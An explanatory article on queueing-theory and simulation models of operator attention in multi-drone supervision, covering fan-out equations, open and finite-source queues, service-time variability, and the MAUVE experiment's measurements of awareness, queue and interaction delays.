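# Queueing and Simulation Models of Operator Attention and Vehicle Wait Times

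## The operator as a server of vehicle requests

Queueing and simulation models of operator attention estimate how many uncrewed vehicles one person can look after and how long the vehicles sit idle while that person is busy elsewhere. The mathematics comes from queueing theory, the study of systems such as telephone exchanges and shop counters, where customers arrive, wait their turn and leave. Here the customers are vehicles that need a decision, and the server is the operator.

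Suppose an operator supervises four drones, each on a route that its autopilot can follow unaided. One drone reaches its target area and needs approval for its next step just as another loses a sensor and needs a new route. The operator can think through only one of these problems at a time and deals with the approval first. That takes a minute, during which the drone with the failed sensor circles. It waits because the two requests came together, not because the operator made a mistake or wasted time. Researchers call this queue delay, and distinguish it from the delay while the operator works out and sends an answer, and from the delay before the operator notices a problem at all.

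### Terms

In supervisory control, the operator gives a vehicle goals and steps in when needed, without steering it continuously. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009), a doctoral thesis at MIT, gives the example that the operator of a drone under this kind of control never sees the angle to which its actuators move the ailerons. The operator still does the work that takes judgment, such as choosing targets, reading sensor images and dealing with surprises, and that work comes in bursts.

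Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without help before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe how it can end suddenly, with an engine failure, or slowly, as errors in a navigation unit add up until the vehicle is too far off course. In queueing terms, the end of a neglect time is the arrival of a new request.

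Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on a vehicle to restore its performance to an acceptable level. In queueing theory, this is the service time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, divide it into understanding the robot's situation, deciding what instruction to give, and entering the instruction through the interface. Only the last is easy to observe, because timing the first two would require knowing what the operator was thinking.

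Utilization is the share of time the operator is busy serving requests. Cummings and Mitchell count perceiving, thinking and acting as busy time, and cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once utilization passed 70%.

The switching strategy is the rule by which the operator picks the next vehicle or task to serve. It affects wait times even when the total work is the same. If a one-minute request and a five-minute request arrive together, the vehicle served second waits one minute if the operator takes the short request first and five minutes if the operator takes the long one first. Switching itself also takes time, because the operator has to recall what the next vehicle was doing, and Nehme cites experiments that found such a delay even between simple tasks.

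Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. It belongs in a queueing model because the operator cannot start serving a request without knowing that it exists. Overload can reduce situation awareness, and Cummings and Mitchell point out that boredom can too.

Modeling an operator as a single server assumes that people handle one task at a time. People do some things in parallel, such as steering while watching traffic. Nehme cites a model of driving that has several servers, one for each mental channel, and that performed much like human drivers. For problems that need reasoning, Nehme sides with an older line of research in which people solve complex problems one at a time. Both views can be right because they concern different levels of mental work. The single-server model is therefore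 safest when each request requires a real decision, and less safe when the operator only has to glance and click.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Before the drones, Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, applied the idea to the pilot of a high-performance jet, who can look at only one instrument at a time while the rest wait. In his model, an instrument's priority depends on how much harm would follow if its reading passed a danger threshold and how likely it is to have done so since the pilot last looked. At every instant, the pilot looks at the instrument with the highest priority.

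Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) give a fuller account in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, a report for NASA. They define an instrument's priority as its cost multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it has passed the danger mark. An instrument with a cost of 5 and a probability of 0.5 has a priority of 5. An instrument with a cost of only 1 has a higher priority, 9, when its probability is 0.9. So the pilot will look at even an unimportant dial after ignoring it for long enough. Because the priorities change with every reading, they thought a formula for this queue would be very difficult or impossible to find, so they simulated it on a computer.

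Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968), in *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation*, tested the model against the eye movements of three pilots, recorded with electrodes in a Link trainer, a ground-based flight simulator. They then simulated seven stretches of these flights, taken from level flight and the start of a descent, a full-circle turn, and a landing approach. Each simulation produced 240 looks of 0.4 seconds, or 96 seconds of flight. The predicted share of looks at an instrument differed from the recorded share by an average of 1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the stretch, and the error was largest for the landing approach. A rival model, in which a pilot looks at each instrument as often as the speed of its fluctuations requires, correlated less well with the recordings.

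The agreement is good, but it came partly from fitting the model to the pilots. The costs and danger marks came from questionnaires that the pilots filled in afterwards, and other constants came from trial runs, so the model needed some tuning for each pilot and each phase of flight. One pilot had erased the first set of costs for the landing approach and written in new ones. The new ones gave distorted results, so the team went back to the erased figures, which were still readable and fitted better. The test supports the claim that a queue can reproduce how a pilot divides attention. It is much weaker evidence that the model could predict the behaviour of a pilot nobody had measured, and Senders and colleagues themselves thought it premature to use the model for design.

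A cockpit instrument also differs from a vehicle in a way that affects the mathematics, because it rejoins the queue almost as soon as the pilot looks away, whereas a vehicle works for a while after being served. Air traffic control is a closer match. In 1978 Schmidt modelled a controller as a single server whose customers were tasks, which were spotting and resolving conflicts between aircraft, and routine routing. Lee, Kolling and Lewis report in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* that the average delay to a task in Schmidt's model rose rapidly as the controller's utilization went from 65% to 75%, even though the controller still had at least a quarter of the time free.

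### Why the military wanted a prediction

In the 2000s, a drone took two operators on average, not counting the people who maintained, launched and recovered it. The US Air Force's Predator and the Army's Shadow each needed one person to navigate and another to work the payload, and robots on land and at sea each needed at least one operator. The Air Force was short of Predator operators. The Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned aircraft called for a single operator to control several vehicles, and Congress, in the defence authorization act for 2001, had required that a third of Army vehicles be unmanned by 2015.

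Whether one person could do this safely was unclear. Nehme reports that the Air Force had lost 53 of the 139 Predators delivered through 2007, and studies attributed most drone accidents to human error, often with a faulty design or organisation behind it. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators in simulations with different degrees of automation had managed anywhere from one to twelve aircraft, and from one to eight ground vehicles. Each result applied only to the interface, mission and automation tested. A new design therefore needed a new experiment, which was slow and expensive, and experimenters could not test a system that existed only on paper.

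A model that could make a forecast from a few measured times was therefore worth paying for. The Office of Naval Research supported Nehme's thesis and the work of Cummings and Mitchell. Boeing and Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, also funded Cummings and Mitchell. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, funded Crandall and Cummings.

### The fan-out equation

The simplest forecast came from robotics. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy and fan-out as a measure of how much of the user's attention the robot requires. Fan-out is the estimated maximum number of similar, independent vehicles that one operator can handle. A year later Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, presented an equation for it. They measured fan-out directly and used the equation to calculate how much effort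 each interaction took, which is sensible because effort is so hard to observe. The equation was thus used at first to evaluate interfaces as well as to determine crew size.

In the form that the drone researchers took up, it reads:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In each cycle, the operator serves a vehicle and then leaves it to run by itself. During this neglect time the operator is free to serve other vehicles, so the number of interactions that fit into it is the number of extra vehicles the operator can take on. The "+ 1" counts the original vehicle.

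Suppose a drone can run unaided for 300 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention. Fan-out is 300/60 + 1 = 6, because six 60-second interactions fill the 360-second cycle. A better interface that cuts each interaction to 30 seconds raises fan-out to 11, and so does better autonomy that instead lets the drone run for 600 seconds. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) also describes autonomy and interface design as together determining how much free time an operator has for other robots.

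With the same figures, each drone takes up 60 of every 360 seconds, or a sixth of the operator's time. Utilization is therefore 67% with four drones, 83% with five, and 100% with six. The fan-out equation gives the number of drones at which the operator has no free time. Full utilization is well above the 70% at which Cummings and Mitchell report that performance suffers, and above the range in which Schmidt found delays climbing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore treat the equation as an ideal upper bound.

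The bound also depends on the performance level chosen as acceptable, because neglect time lasts until performance falls below that level. If a commander tolerates twice as much drift before calling a drone off course, and neglect time doubles as a result, fan-out rises from 6 to 11 although neither the drone nor the operator has changed. Nehme objects that the right level depends on the mission's goal, which may be to visit as many targets as possible, limit the operator's workload or keep waits short, and that the equation cannot represent tradeoffs among these goals.

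The two times also depend on each other. The equation favors short interactions, but Crandall and Cummings warn that shorter interactions are not always more efficient. An operator who hurries may leave a robot with a poor plan, so it needs help again sooner.

Even with both times measured properly, the equation holds only if requests never overlap, the operator notices each one at once, and averages are enough to describe the times. The four drones at the beginning of this section violated the first condition. An operator who takes half a minute to notice each problem violates the second, leaving a vehicle idle for half a minute in every cycle, and the formula does not include this delay.

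The problem with relying on averages is harder to see. Suppose all six drones need help at the same instant, every neglect time is exactly 300 seconds, and every interaction takes exactly 60. The last drone in line waits five minutes, but only once. The operator finishes with the drones a minute apart, so they come back a minute apart, and none of them waits again as long as the times stay perfectly regular.

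If one interaction runs to 90 seconds, each of the other five drones waits 30 seconds when its turn comes, so a 30-second overrun causes 150 seconds of waiting. A shorter interaction does not make up for this delay. If the operator finishes with a drone in 30 seconds, the next request is not yet due, so the operator sits idle for 30 seconds, and the drone released early returns early and has to wait. The average interaction still takes 60 seconds and the equation still gives six, yet vehicles wait after both the long interaction and the short one. With four evenly spaced drones, the same 90-second interaction would have delayed none of them, because the operator would normally have 30 seconds free before the next request.

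## What queueing mathematics predicts for one operator

In practice, the time a drone runs before it needs help varies, and so does the time the operator takes to fix a problem. A drone might run for one minute or ten, and a fix might take seconds or several minutes. A queueing model keeps the two averages from the fan-out equation, lets individual times vary randomly around them, and calculates the average wait.

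Theorists usually start with the exponential distribution, mainly because it keeps the algebra short. It assumes that the chance a drone will need help in the next second is the same however long the drone has already run. With a mean neglect time of 300 seconds, 18% of neglect times are shorter than a minute. With a mean service time of 60 seconds, 37% of services take more than a minute and 5% take more than three.

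### The open queue

The simplest model is the open single-server queue, written M/M/1. The two Ms mean that the times between requests and the service times are both "memoryless", the property just described, and the 1 is the number of servers. "Open" means that requests come from outside at a steady average rate, however many are already in line.

Let λ be the average number of requests per second and b the average service time in seconds. Utilization, ρ, is then λ × b. Four drones that each need help every 300 seconds together send one request every 75 seconds, and if each request takes 60 seconds, the operator is busy 80% of the time.

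Now let p(n) be the share of time during which the operator has n requests in hand, counting the one in service. Over a long period, the number in hand must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls from n to n − 1. It rises at rate λ whenever it stands at n − 1, and it falls at rate 1/b whenever it stands at n. Therefore

λ × p(n − 1) = p(n) / b, or p(n) = ρ × p(n − 1)

Each share is ρ times the one before it, and the shares must add up to 1, so p(0) is 1 − ρ. At 80% utilization, the operator has no requests in hand for 20% of the time, one for 16%, two for 12.8%, and so on. The average number in hand is ρ / (1 − ρ), which is four at this utilization.

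Little's law converts this number into a time. It states that L = λW, where L is the average number of requests in hand and W the average time that a request spends there. In one hour, 48 requests arrive. Four requests in hand throughout the hour make 4 × 3,600 = 14,400 request-seconds, and 14,400 shared among 48 requests is 300 seconds each. Of those 300 seconds, 60 are service and 240 are queue delay. In general,

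mean wait = b × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, apply these formulas to a remote pilot's radio calls.

People used Little's law before anyone had proved it in general. Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, plotted the number of customers present against time and used the fact that the area under the curve equals the total time customers spend there, apart from some overlap at the two ends that becomes negligible over a long period. The proof assumes a steady state but almost nothing about the variation in arrival and service times, the number of servers, or the order of service. The law therefore holds under any strategy the operator uses to switch between vehicles. An experimenter can use it to find the mean wait without timing individual waits, by counting the waiting vehicles at regular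 intervals and the requests over the whole session.

Delays climb steeply because the average wait is proportional to ρ / (1 − ρ). At 50% utilization the average wait is one service time, at 80% it is four, at 90% nine, and at 95% nineteen. Waits grow this fast because a busy operator clears a backlog slowly. When new requests take up 80% of the operator's time, only 20% is left for old ones, so a backlog containing ten minutes of work takes 50 minutes to clear. At 95% it takes more than three hours, and other bunches of requests arrive in the meantime. At 100% the operator has no spare time, and the average wait grows without limit. Between 65% and 75%, the range in which Schmidt's simulated air traffic controller fell behind, the average wait under this formula rises from 1.9 to 3 service times.

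Some requests wait much longer than the average. At 80% utilization with one-minute services, 29% of requests wait more than five minutes and 11% wait more than ten.

### The finite-source queue

For four drones the open queue gives a wait of four minutes, and for five it gives no steady state, because five requests every 300 seconds fill all of the operator's time. Both results are far too pessimistic. Four drones can never have more than four requests outstanding, yet in the open queue at 80% utilization the operator has five or more outstanding for a third of the time. This happens because the open queue receives a request every 75 seconds on average, even when three of the four drones are already in line. A drone that is circling and waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so the arrival rate should fall as the queue grows.

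The finite-source queue, also known as the machine-repair model, includes this effect. The second name comes from the factory problem of one repairman who looks after a group of machines. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2004) applies the same mathematics to trains that carry coal from several mines to a single unloader, and to terminals that share one computer.

The derivation again balances rises against falls. Let N be the number of drones and r the service time divided by the neglect time, here 60/300 = 0.2. While n drones need help, only N − n are still running and able to send a request, so

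p(n + 1) = (N − n) × r × p(n)

For four drones, the multipliers are 4 × 0.2, 3 × 0.2, 2 × 0.2 and 1 × 0.2. If p(0) is given a weight of 1, the weights for one to four drones needing help are 0.8, 0.48, 0.192 and 0.0384. All five add up to 2.5104, and dividing by that sum gives the shares of time:

- no drone needs help: 39.8%
- one drone, which the operator is serving: 31.9%
- two drones, one of them waiting: 19.1%
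- three drones, two of them waiting: 7.6%
- four drones, three of them waiting: 1.5%

The operator is busy whenever at least one drone needs help, which is 60% of the time. The mean wait follows from the length of a drone's cycle. In each cycle a drone runs, waits and takes up b seconds of the operator's time, so utilization equals N × b divided by the length of the cycle. Turned round, this gives

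mean wait = N × b / utilization − (neglect time + service time)

For four drones, the average cycle is 240 / 0.602 = 399 seconds. Subtracting 300 seconds of running and 60 of service leaves a wait of 39 seconds. Little's law gives the same wait, since on average 0.39 drones are waiting and the operator receives a request about every 100 seconds instead of every 75.

Larger fleets do not require the whole list of states, because Sztrik also gives a shortcut from each fleet size to the next:

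utilization with N drones = N × r / (N × r + 1 − utilization with N − 1 drones)

The calculation starts with a single drone, which occupies the operator for 60 of every 360 seconds, or 16.7% of the time. Two drones give 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.833) = 32%, three give 47%, and four give 60%, as before. The formula uses the smaller fleet because a new request joins, on average, the queue that the other N − 1 drones would form on their own. With six drones, a new request has an average of 1.42 others ahead of it, in service or in line, so its average wait is 1.42 × 60 = 85 seconds.

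| Drones | Mean wait if all times are exact | Mean wait, open queue | Mean wait, finite-source queue | Utilization, finite-source queue | Average number of drones running, finite-source queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 s | 40 s | 10 s | 32% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 s | 240 s | 39 s | 60% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0 s | no steady state | 60 s | 72% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0 s | no steady state | 85 s | 81% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 120 s | no steady state | 156 s | 93% | 4.6 |

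The open queue is still the better model when requests do not depend on the state of the vehicles. New targets can appear on the operator's map while every drone is waiting, and an aircraft that keeps flying past checkpoints may have two radio calls due at once. The two models give nearly the same results when the fleet is very large and each vehicle rarely makes requests, because one waiting vehicle then hardly changes the arrival rate.

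### What fan-out leaves out

The fan-out equation predicts that one operator can handle six drones while fully occupied, with no waiting. With the same averages, the finite-source queue predicts that an operator handling six drones is idle 19% of the time and that the mean wait is 85 seconds. Idle time and waiting occur together because requests come in bunches, and the operator cannot use the gaps between them to work ahead.

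Sztrik derives the fan-out expression too, as the "saturation number" of a finite-source queue, and describes it as the largest number of customers that one could schedule without interference if all times were constant. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, gives two upper limits on the average number of factory machines running, which also apply to drones. If the operator never rests, one drone leaves service every 60 seconds and runs for 300, so at most five can be running on average. If no drone ever waits, each runs for 300 of every 360 seconds, so at most five sixths of the fleet can be running on average. The two limits are equal for a fleet of six, which is the fan-out. The true average is below both limits, and the gap is widest at six drones, so the fan-out equation is least accurate at the fleet size it recommends. At that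 size, four drones run on average instead of five.

The finite-source queue also has no point at which the operator suddenly fails. The sixth drone adds 0.47 to the average number running, and the eighth adds 0.25. In very large fleets, each extra drone adds almost nothing to that average but lengthens each drone's wait by another 60 seconds. So how many drones is too many depends on what a drone costs and how much harm a wait does. A limit on utilization gives a definite answer. The 70% limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite would allow four drones here, since five bring utilization to 72%.

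For a vehicle with a deadline, the spread of waits matters more than the mean. In the fleet of six drones, the operator serves 28% of requests immediately, but 16% wait more than three minutes. The mean is also sensitive to small changes in service time. If switching between drones adds ten seconds to each 60-second service, the mean wait rises from 85 to 117 seconds.

### Uneven service times

How much the service times vary has an effect of its own, separate from their average. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the size of this effect for the open queue, and *The M/G/1 system*, also lecture notes from Eindhoven, derives it in a few lines. A new request must wait for the operator to finish the current service, if there is one, and then for everyone already in line. With probability ρ the operator is busy, and the current service has an average of R seconds still to go. Each request in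 line takes b seconds, and by Little's law the average number in line is λ times the mean wait. So

mean wait = λ × mean wait × b + ρ × R, or mean wait = ρ × R / (1 − ρ)

It would be natural to suppose that R is half of an average service. It is longer, because a request is more likely to arrive during a long service than during a short one. Suppose half of all services take 10 seconds and half take 110. The average is 60, but the long services fill 110 of every 120 seconds of work, so 92% of the requests that find the operator busy arrive during a long one. They have an average of 51 seconds to wait before the operator is free, not 30. The general expression is

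R = b × (1 + c²) / 2

where c is the standard deviation of the service time divided by its mean. It is 0 when every service takes the same time and 1 for the exponential distribution.

In the open queue at 80% utilization, with a mean service time of 60 seconds, the mean wait is 120 seconds if service times are constant and 240 seconds, as found earlier, if they are exponential. If nine problems in ten take 20 seconds and the tenth takes seven minutes, the mean service time is still 60 seconds, but c is 2 and the mean wait is 600 seconds. The fan-out equation gives the same result for all three cases.

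Suppose one interface improvement cuts the 20-second problems to 10 seconds, and another cuts the seven-minute problems to five and a half minutes. Each saves an average of nine seconds of work per request, but the first reduces the wait from 600 seconds to 369, while the second reduces it to 234. A designer should therefore focus on the rare, difficult problems.

Uneven service times also lengthen waits in a finite fleet, but by less, because the queue cannot exceed the fleet size. For four drones, the three distributions give mean waits of 24, 39 and 68 seconds. For six drones, the mean wait is 62 seconds even when every service takes exactly 60 seconds, because requests arrive at random.

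*Machine-repairmen problem* shows that when service times are exponential, by contrast, the share of time in each state depends only on the average neglect time, not on how neglect times are distributed. Making the drones' requests perfectly regular would therefore not shorten the queue if service times stayed exponential. When collecting data for such a model, an average is enough for neglect times, but service times also need a measure of spread.

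Real service times can vary much less than the exponential distribution implies. Saephan and Sadler timed 1,075 radio calls in a simulated air taxi service. When a pilot managed four aircraft, a call took 14.6 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 5.8, so c, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.4, compared with 1 for exponential times. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula then predicts queue delays that are 58% of those from the M/M/1 formula at any given utilization. Radio calls follow a script of request, reply and readback, so times for unscripted tasks such as diagnosing a failed sensor probably vary more.

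All of these formulas also assume that requests arrive independently, but jamming or bad weather can strike several drones at once. *The M/G/1 system* includes a formula for requests that arrive in groups. If requests always arrived in pairs, at the same total rate and with exponentially distributed service times, the wait at 80% utilization would rise from 240 to 390 seconds.

### A fleet that keeps the person busy

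A robot arm on a bench loses little by waiting, whereas a waiting drone burns fuel or misses its target, so with robot arms the person's time may be the scarcer resource. *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which one person works with several arms to collect training examples for robots. A planning program moves each arm through the easy parts of a task, such as carrying a coffee pod to the machine. When an arm reaches a step that needs human control, such as inserting the pod, it joins a queue. The person steers it through that step with a smartphone, then moves on to the next arm in line.

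The aim was that the person should never be idle. If the person finishes R_H steps per minute and the program brings each free robot to a new step at a rate of R_T per minute, the fleet needs

N ≥ 1 + R_H / R_T

The "1" is the robot that the person is steering. With 60-second human steps and 300 seconds of automatic work between them, the result is six robots. This is the fan-out equation with the inequality reversed. For the drones, six is the most the operator can handle without making any of them wait, and for the robot arms it is the fewest that keep the person occupied.

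The derivation also relies on averages, so it fails in the same way. If the times are exponentially distributed, an operator is idle 19% of the time with six robots, 7% with eight and 2% with ten. A waiting robot arm costs little, so the remedy is to add more arms.

But people need breaks, so Mandlekar and colleagues multiply R_H / R_T by the share of time the person is working. Someone who rests half the time would need 3.5 robots, or in practice four, because the queue fills up during the breaks. This works only if the breaks are short, because four robots can leave at most four steps waiting, or four minutes of work, whether the person is away for ten minutes or an hour.

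In a pilot study, 15 people collected demonstrations of three simulated tasks, spending ten minutes per task with the new system and ten with ordinary remote control. They averaged 28.7 demonstrations with the new system and 11.2 with remote control on the coffee task, 49.8 and 11.1 on placing a nut on a peg, and 15.1 and 7.8 on a three-piece assembly. The new system also took over part of each task, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the queue.

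### One server or several

The models so far treat the operator as a single server who works on one request at a time. Psychologists disagree about how well this describes people. In multiple-resource theory, a person has several limited pools of attention. Which pools a task uses depends on whether it involves perceiving and thinking or responding, whether its material is verbal or spatial, whether it is heard or seen, and, if seen, whether it needs focused or peripheral vision. Two tasks interfere less when they draw on different pools. An operator can listen to a radio call while following a drone's track on a map, but cannot read two text messages at once.

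Liu (1997), in *Queueing network modeling of human performance of concurrent spatial and verbal tasks*, combined concurrent work and queueing in a single model, a network of three servers. Two tasks can proceed at the same time if they use different servers, but a queue forms when both need the same one. In this model, a spatial and a verbal task interfere because of these queues, and a strictly serial operator is the special case in which every task needs the same server.

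The evidence for a serial bottleneck is older. When two signals come a fraction of a second apart, people respond late to the second, as if they had to settle on a response to the first before dealing with it. In 1952 the psychologist Alan Welford explained this delay by proposing that decisions pass through a single channel.

Nehme draws on Welford in modeling the operator as a single server for work that needs reasoning. Nehme also cites John Senders, one of the creators of the instrument-scanning model, who argued that an operator takes in information as separate samples and does not control continuously. This argument fits vehicles that send occasional requests better than it fits a car that needs constant steering.

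A single request can combine perception with reasoning, so the level of the task does not always determine which model to use. Suppose the operator spends 20 of the 60 seconds listening to a spoken status report, which they can do while deciding about another drone, and only the remaining 40 seconds need undivided thought. If we ignore any overlap between reports, the 20 seconds no longer hold up the queue and count as part of the drone's time away from it. The ratio r then falls from 0.2 to 40/320 = 0.125, fan-out rises from six to nine, and the mean wait for six drones falls from 85 seconds to 33. If the operator has to stop thinking to listen, the original figures still apply.

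Timing an uninterrupted interaction cannot show which case applies, since it lasts 60 seconds in both. An experimenter would have to observe what happens when two requests overlap, or time the parts of an interaction separately. Timing the parts is difficult because, as Crandall and Cummings noted, only the entry of the instruction is easy to observe.

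## Experiments that measured vehicle wait times

A drone can also wait while the operator has time to spare, because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. The queueing formulas leave this out, since in them a free operator always turns to the next request at once. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, measured how much each cause contributed to waiting in a simulated mission with four drones. Most of the waiting came from requests that the operators appeared not to have noticed. Cummings and Mitchell used the same data again in 2006 and in 2008, when they revised the fan-out equation based on it.

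### Three delays

Cummings and Mitchell divide a vehicle's waiting time into three kinds of delay. During queue delay, the operator is busy with another vehicle. During interaction delay, the operator is working out a solution for the waiting vehicle and sending it. During awareness delay, the operator has not realised that the vehicle needs attention.

Suppose drone A loses a sensor and the operator starts handling the failure at once. Drone B flies into a threat area 20 seconds later. The operator deals with both problems. Drone A then reaches a target and circles, waiting for permission to fire, but the operator is reading messages on another screen and doesn't notice the request for a minute and a half.

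| Time | Drone A | Drone B | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 s | interaction delay | running | working on A |
| 20–60 s | interaction delay | queue delay | working on A |
| 60–120 s | running | interaction delay | working on B |
| 120–200 s | running | running | free |
| 200–290 s | awareness delay | running | has not noticed A |
| 290–350 s | interaction delay | running | working on A |

The two drones waited a total of 310 seconds, with 180 seconds of interaction delay, 40 of queue delay and 90 of awareness delay. The periods when at least one drone was waiting add up to only 270 seconds, because both were waiting from the 20-second mark to the 60-second mark.

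Queue delay depends on interaction delay. If the operator had fixed drone A's sensor problem in 30 seconds instead of 60, drone B would also have waited 30 seconds less. Awareness delay needs a different remedy, such as an alarm when a drone starts to circle.

Cummings and Mitchell also wanted to measure how long operators took to reorient themselves to each drone, but could not because their software logged cursor movements and clicks, which show when an operator turned to a drone but not when the operator understood its situation. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz obtained separate times for intervening and for acquiring situation awareness with semi-autonomous ground vehicles.

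### The revised fan-out equation

A waiting drone has already dropped below the acceptable level of performance, so for the drone a wait has the same effect as a longer interaction. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waits to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queue delay + awareness delay) + 1

If a drone runs for 300 seconds, goes unnoticed for 20, waits in line for 20 and then takes 60 seconds of the operator's time, the equation that includes wait times gives 300/100 + 1 = 4 drones. The original equation, which leaves them out, gives six.

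Interaction delay does not appear in the formula because the 2008 paper treats it as part of interaction time. Mitchell and colleagues instead counted it in the total wait and then subtracted it in the denominator. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, also include it in the total wait but leave it out of the denominator. All three versions give the same fan-out but different "wait times", so anyone comparing published totals has to check which definition each paper uses.

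### The MAUVE experiment

The Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE) is a two-screen simulation in which one person supervises four identical drones on a mission to destroy air defences. One screen shows a map, and the other shows the schedule, messages from the drones, and a chat window where a simulated commander asks questions.

Each session lasted 30 minutes and contained 19 targets. The drones flew their planned routes unaided, but a drone that reached a target circled there until it got a command. The operator had ten seconds to start arming the weapon and another 20 seconds to fire. Some targets also needed a damage assessment, which took the drone 45 seconds. The original plan brought each drone to its targets 30 seconds early, so an operator who followed it would miss no targets as long as nothing unexpected happened.

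Unexpected events then disrupted the plan. For example, a new target or threat area appeared, or a drone developed a fault and had to return home. The quiet session had seven such events and the busy session had 13, sometimes two or three within a minute. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real strike.

The team compared four versions of the schedule display, each with more automation than the one before:

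- manual: a table of target times and expected arrival times
- passive: the same information as a coloured timeline for each drone, reaching 15 minutes ahead
- active: the timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and a recommended change to relieve them
- super-active: the timeline, with the computer arming and firing by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

Twelve people took part, ten men and two women, with an average age of 26. Nine were officers or in officer training, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed both sessions with the same version of the display. Three people used each version, and there were 24 sessions in all.

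To find the delays, the team reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, messages, drone positions logged every ten seconds, screenshots and an observer's notes. A wait began when, for example, an arming window opened or a drone entered a threat area, and ended with the click that solved the problem. The team assumed that operators were always attending to the drone they had selected. Waiting time counted as interaction delay if the waiting drone was selected, as queue delay if the operator was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one promptly afterwards, and as awareness delay otherwise.

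### How long the drones waited

| Delay | Mean per session | Shortest and longest | Share of waiting, quiet session | Share of waiting, busy session | Correlation with performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 19 s, 299 s | about 32% | about 17% | −0.26 |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 0 s, 182 s | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
| Awareness | 263.7 s | 10 s, 831 s | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |

The 2005 report shows that these means are totals for a session. Mitchell and colleagues list them beside other session-level measures, such as the performance score, and multiplying each of the three means by 24, the number of sessions, gives a whole number of seconds. The 81.5 seconds is easy to misread as the length of one interaction because the 2008 paper gives it right after defining interaction delay as the time from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution. A session had 19 targets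 and at least seven unexpected events, so a modeler who used 81.5 seconds as the service time for one request would probably make that time several times too long.

The same caution applies to the revised equation. It sums the delays from every queue and every lapse in a mission, so neglect time and interaction time must also be totals for the whole mission, or all four quantities must be averages per request. Combining session totals for the delays with a neglect time of 300 seconds and an interaction time of 60 seconds would give a meaningless result of 300/359 + 1, or 1.8 drones.

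At least one drone was waiting for an average of 346 seconds per session, or 19% of the time. The three means add up to more, 380 seconds, because different delays sometimes overlapped.

Some of this waiting time was assigned rather than measured. The team counted each missed target as 30 seconds of waiting, the full length of the arming and firing windows, and each missed damage assessment as 45 seconds. The operators missed 60 targets in the 12 busy sessions and 14 in the quiet ones, which adds an average of about 93 seconds per session, roughly a quarter of all the waiting. Some of these misses reflect the scenario more than the operators, since 10 of the 12 operators missed the same target in the busy session, and nine of the 14 misses in the quiet session were also of a single target.

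The comparison between quiet and busy sessions is the more reliable part of the results because each participant did both. Queue delay and awareness delay were significantly longer in the busy session, but interaction delay was not. Awareness delay was the largest of the three in both sessions, and their shares did not differ significantly between the four displays.

The comparison between displays is weaker because only three people used each one, and awareness delay ranged from ten seconds in one session to nearly 14 minutes in another. One distracted person could greatly change a group's average. The display significantly affected interaction delay, which was shorter with the active and super-active versions. Its effect was borderline for queue delay and not significant for awareness delay. In the busy session, awareness delay was significantly longer with the active display than with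 the super-active one, but the team made that comparison after seeing that the active group's average stood out.

### Why the active display did worst

Mitchell and colleagues expected the passive and active displays to produce the least awareness delay, because those displays would keep operators involved without overloading them. In the busy session, the group with the active display had the most awareness delay and the lowest performance scores. In the quiet session, the four groups' scores did not differ significantly.

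The trouble came from a button for requesting a later time on a target. Operators could use it to save a target they were about to miss or to spread out their work. The chance of approval depended on how early they asked:

chance of approval = 1 − e^(−t/450)

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead succeeds 86% of the time, one made five minutes ahead 49%, and one made a minute ahead about one time in eight. The operators did not know the formula, only that it paid to ask early. Each reply took five seconds, and they could not send another request in the meantime.

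The active display highlighted every period in which several drones would need the operator at once and recommended moving a target to relieve it. But moving one target changed the drone's arrival times at all its later targets, so solving one conflict could create another. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2006) reports that operators with this display averaged 27 requests in the busy session, compared with 5 for the manual table, 16 for the passive timeline and 12 for the super-active version.

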